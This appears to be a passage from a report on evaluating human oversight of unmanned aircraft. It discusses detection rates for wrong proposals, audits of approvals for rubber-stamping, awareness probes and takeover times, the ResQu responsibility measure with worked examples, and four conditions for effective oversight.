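Suppose an aircraft sends 200 proposals, ten of them (5 per cent) wrong, and the operator rejects two. At least eight wrong proposals go through, so the detection rate is at most 20 per cent. It is zero if both rejected proposals were sound.

This calculation needs an error rate from a source other than the operator's own approvals because, as Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a record of human acceptance does not establish that the accepted item is correct. It can be done without identifying which proposals were wrong. If 5 per cent is a long-run average, the number of errors in a particular set of 200 will vary, but the chance that two or fewer were wrong is only about 0.2 per cent, so sampling variation is an unlikely explanation.

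A high number of rejections is weaker evidence of how well an operator checks proposals than a low number. The operator in the low-pass example, who stops 70 per cent of wrong proposals and rejects 5 per cent of right ones, would reject an average of 16.5 of the 200 proposals, 10 of which are wrong (0.7 × 10 + 0.05 × 190 = 16.5). Someone who rejected 16 at random would have a similar total but would stop fewer than one wrong proposal on average. If a manager set a target for rejections, operators would probably meet it, mostly by rejecting proposals that were easy to refuse.

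*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the same warning about correction rates in AI oversight generally. It recommends considering these rates alongside the reasons for rejection, review times, staff training and a qualitative review of individual cases.

Reviewing approvals is more informative than reviewing only rejections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. If a reviewer examined 40 of the 198 approvals, chosen at random, the sample would have about an 84 per cent chance of including at least one of the eight wrong ones. The reviewer would still have to recognise it as wrong, preferably with evidence the operator didn't have, such as the aircraft's later measurements.

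*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends asking people to document their reasons for agreeing with a machine as well as for disagreeing. If only rejections need an explanation, approving is easier. But 20 seconds of typing with every answer would bring the total work for the operator of twelve aircraft, who answers 72 requests an hour, to 72 minutes an hour. Asking for reasons on a random sample of requests would be more practical, as long as operators could not predict which ones.

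Buyers of unmanned aircraft could also use approval logs to hold suppliers to their contracts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that financial institutions state how autonomously each AI agent works in a form that tests can disprove. An institution's claim fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". A buyer could apply the same rule to a supplier who promises management by consent. The contract would have to define reflexive acceptance, for example as approving more than a tenth of requests faster than anyone could read them.

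### Awareness and time to take over

Situation-awareness probes test whether operators know what is happening. Questions asked while a simulation is paused, like those Xu and colleagues used, are the most objective probes because researchers can compare the answers with the facts. Real flights can't be paused, and operators who learn which questions to expect may memorise fuel levels and neglect the weather. An operator can also answer every question correctly and still approve a bad detour.

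Self-ratings are easier to collect, since people fill them in afterwards. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) used them in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, in which 18 participants monitored a simulated self-driving vehicle and a simulated drone. Hazards could come from eight positions around the ground vehicle and from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone. They rated its situation as more demanding and their understanding of it as lower, but did not report giving it less attention.

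The trials were too short to interrupt, so self-ratings were a reasonable choice. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which questions asked while the screen was frozen measured how accurate people's knowledge was, while self-ratings were more closely related to their confidence. Operators who are confident but wrong can therefore give themselves high ratings.

In the same experiment, participants rated their awareness higher with a vibrating vest than with screens alone, even when the vest was their only source of information. The vest may well have helped them locate approaching vehicles, but it couldn't show them whether a roof had people on it. Awareness ratings help assess approval only if the questions concern the information the approval depends on.

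*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways in which human oversight can reduce harm: people can take over when the machine fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A short takeover time is evidence only that people can do the first of these.

Response time should be measured to the moment the operator sends a command that makes the aircraft safe, since the first key pressed may be the wrong one. An average can also hide failures. If an operator has 10 seconds to prevent a crash and takes 6 seconds in four out of five tests and 16 seconds in the other, the average is 8 seconds, but the aircraft crashes in one of the tests.

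The starting point for timing a crew's response matters even more. The Watchkeeper WK006 crew could probably have sent an abort command within seconds of an alarm, so a test timed from an alarm would have made them look well prepared. In the accident, they had no clear warning in the 58 seconds after the false landing. A test timed from the fault would have included the time needed to notice it.

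Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is the right standard, but accidents are too rare for most operating companies to use it directly. If an approval gate cut the risk of a crash from one in 10,000 flights to one in 20,000, a company with 1,000 flights a year would need decades to see the difference. Planted errors and audits provide evidence much sooner.

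### How much the person determines

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University have proposed a single number for how much a person contributes to a joint decision. Their measure, introduced in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that the machine has not already settled:

responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

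Here Z is the outcome and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(Z) = −Σ p·log₂ p

where p is the probability of each outcome. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. The general version also takes account of what the machine sensed and how it analysed the data.

Suppose the flood aircraft's camera finds 200 roofs, and the software recommends visiting 100 and skipping 100. The operator makes every final decision and reverses ten recommendations of each kind. The aircraft still visits 100 roofs and skips 100, so H(Z) is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. For any one recommendation, there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator reversed it, so the remaining uncertainty is

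−(0.1·log₂ 0.1 + 0.9·log₂ 0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits.

The operator's responsibility is therefore 47 per cent. It would be zero if the operator always followed the software and 100 per cent if the operator's choices had no relation to the recommendations. An operator who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would also score zero, because anyone who knew the recommendation could still predict the outcome.

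The responsibility score is 47 per cent whether the 20 reversals corrected 20 mistakes or caused 20. A low score can be just as misleading. If the software were wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and the operator corrected every error without adding any, the detection rate would be 100 per cent but the responsibility score only about 1 per cent.

An approval log on its own can also give an absurd result. In the log of 200 proposals, the aircraft recommended going ahead every time, so its recommendation does not help predict which two the operator rejected, and the formula gives the operator 100 per cent responsibility. If the log also included 200 cases in which the aircraft recommended doing nothing and the operator agreed, the score would fall to 4 per cent. An evaluator therefore needs a record of the options the aircraft passed over as well as its requests.

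Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students who acted as factory inspectors. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with a red or green signal from a classification system as advice. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped, and the researchers made the overlap larger for half of the students to make their own judgements less accurate. Every student worked with two systems, one right about 87 per cent of the time and the other about 69 per cent.

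| Student and system | Best possible use of the system | What students did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak judge, less accurate system | 69% | 77% |
| Weak judge, accurate system | 12% | 46% |
| Good judge, less accurate system | 87% | 85% |
| Good judge, accurate system | 47% | 60% |

The percentages are responsibility scores. Weak judges with the accurate system took almost four times as much responsibility as they should have, and distinguished good items from defective ones less well than the system did alone. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the signal, so a regulator who required a higher score would have made their performance worse.

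Students in this experiment had a separate source of evidence, while an operator often sees only what the aircraft sends. The model's calculations for weapons also assume that the person and the machine have independent information, and that the person knows how reliable the machine is and uses its advice perfectly. If both also place the same value on each outcome, the person's responsibility falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects. Sensors shared by the aircraft and its operator would probably reduce the person's share of responsibility further.

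The model also ignores time, so it can give the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it. This is a serious omission for an unmanned aircraft, because if the operator is busy or the link fails, the attack is blocked under the first arrangement and goes ahead under the second. The score is also an average over many decisions, whereas an accident investigator needs to know about one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later introduced three retrospective measures, two of which apply to a single past event.

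Despite these problems, the measure can reveal when an approver makes no difference. Operators who score zero after answering thousands of requests have never changed an outcome. Either the machine made no errors or the operators stopped none of them, and an audit of the approvals can help establish which.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Test results can show that oversight is poor without explaining why. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions, all of which a person must meet to reduce risk. The examples and tests in the table apply these conditions to unmanned aircraft.

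| Condition | What the operator needs | How it can fail | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power to act | A way to change the outcome | The link is down, or a rejection has no effect | Send the command and time its effect |
| Access to information | Enough knowledge of the risk and the ways to avert it | The display leaves out the reason for a warning | Planted errors and awareness probes |
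| Self-control | The ability to pay attention, decide and follow through | Lack of sleep, or hours of uneventful monitoring | Repeat the tests late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce risk, with proper regard for other interests | A bonus depends on keeping deliveries moving | Audit approvals where a refusal would have cost the operator money |

Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, as power to act. Access to information requires only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight. Their example of lost self-control is an operator supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, doing work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. This suggests that when an operator stops paying attention, the job may be at fault.

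The conditions fail for different reasons and need different remedies. The WK006 crew had the power to act but lacked information, so a better abort button would not have helped them, though a clear message might have. No message could have helped in the last moments before an MK30 hit the crane.

Some features of the work affect several conditions at once. Time pressure can leave too little time to read the evidence and, in extreme cases, too little to press the button. Training can help with all four conditions. Having to justify decisions may make operators more attentive, but they may stop overriding the system if they have to file a report each time.

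*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on the psychology of work to argue that people are more likely to have the right intentions if their job is motivating and satisfying, although no interface can prevent someone with ill intent from overseeing badly. For an operator who mainly watches aircraft that need no help, making the job more motivating and satisfying may mean adding real planning work between requests.

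According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has power, information and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and is an effective overseer if they also have fitting intentions. This is a stricter standard for responsibility than being named in an approval log. It also differs from Douer and Meyer's measure, under which an operator who reverses recommendations at random has a large share in the outcome, even though they may know almost nothing about the risk.

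Access to information is the hardest of the four conditions to apply. If it requires the operator to recognise each danger and know how to avert it, it already includes detecting the error, and only a test of detection can show whether the operator meets it. An operator can meet all four conditions and still miss the error if access means only that the information is available and understandable. Many of the Boeing 757 pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment approved clearances they should have refused, although they were qualified, could withhold consent and had good reason to fly safely.

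Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. For a particular approval gate, the earlier comparison of expected losses can provide that threshold. In the low-pass example, the gate needed a detection rate of about 58 per cent to be better than a ban. If the company measured a rate of 40 per cent using planted errors, it could use the four conditions to help look for the cause, and it would do better to keep the aircraft away from the roof until it found one.
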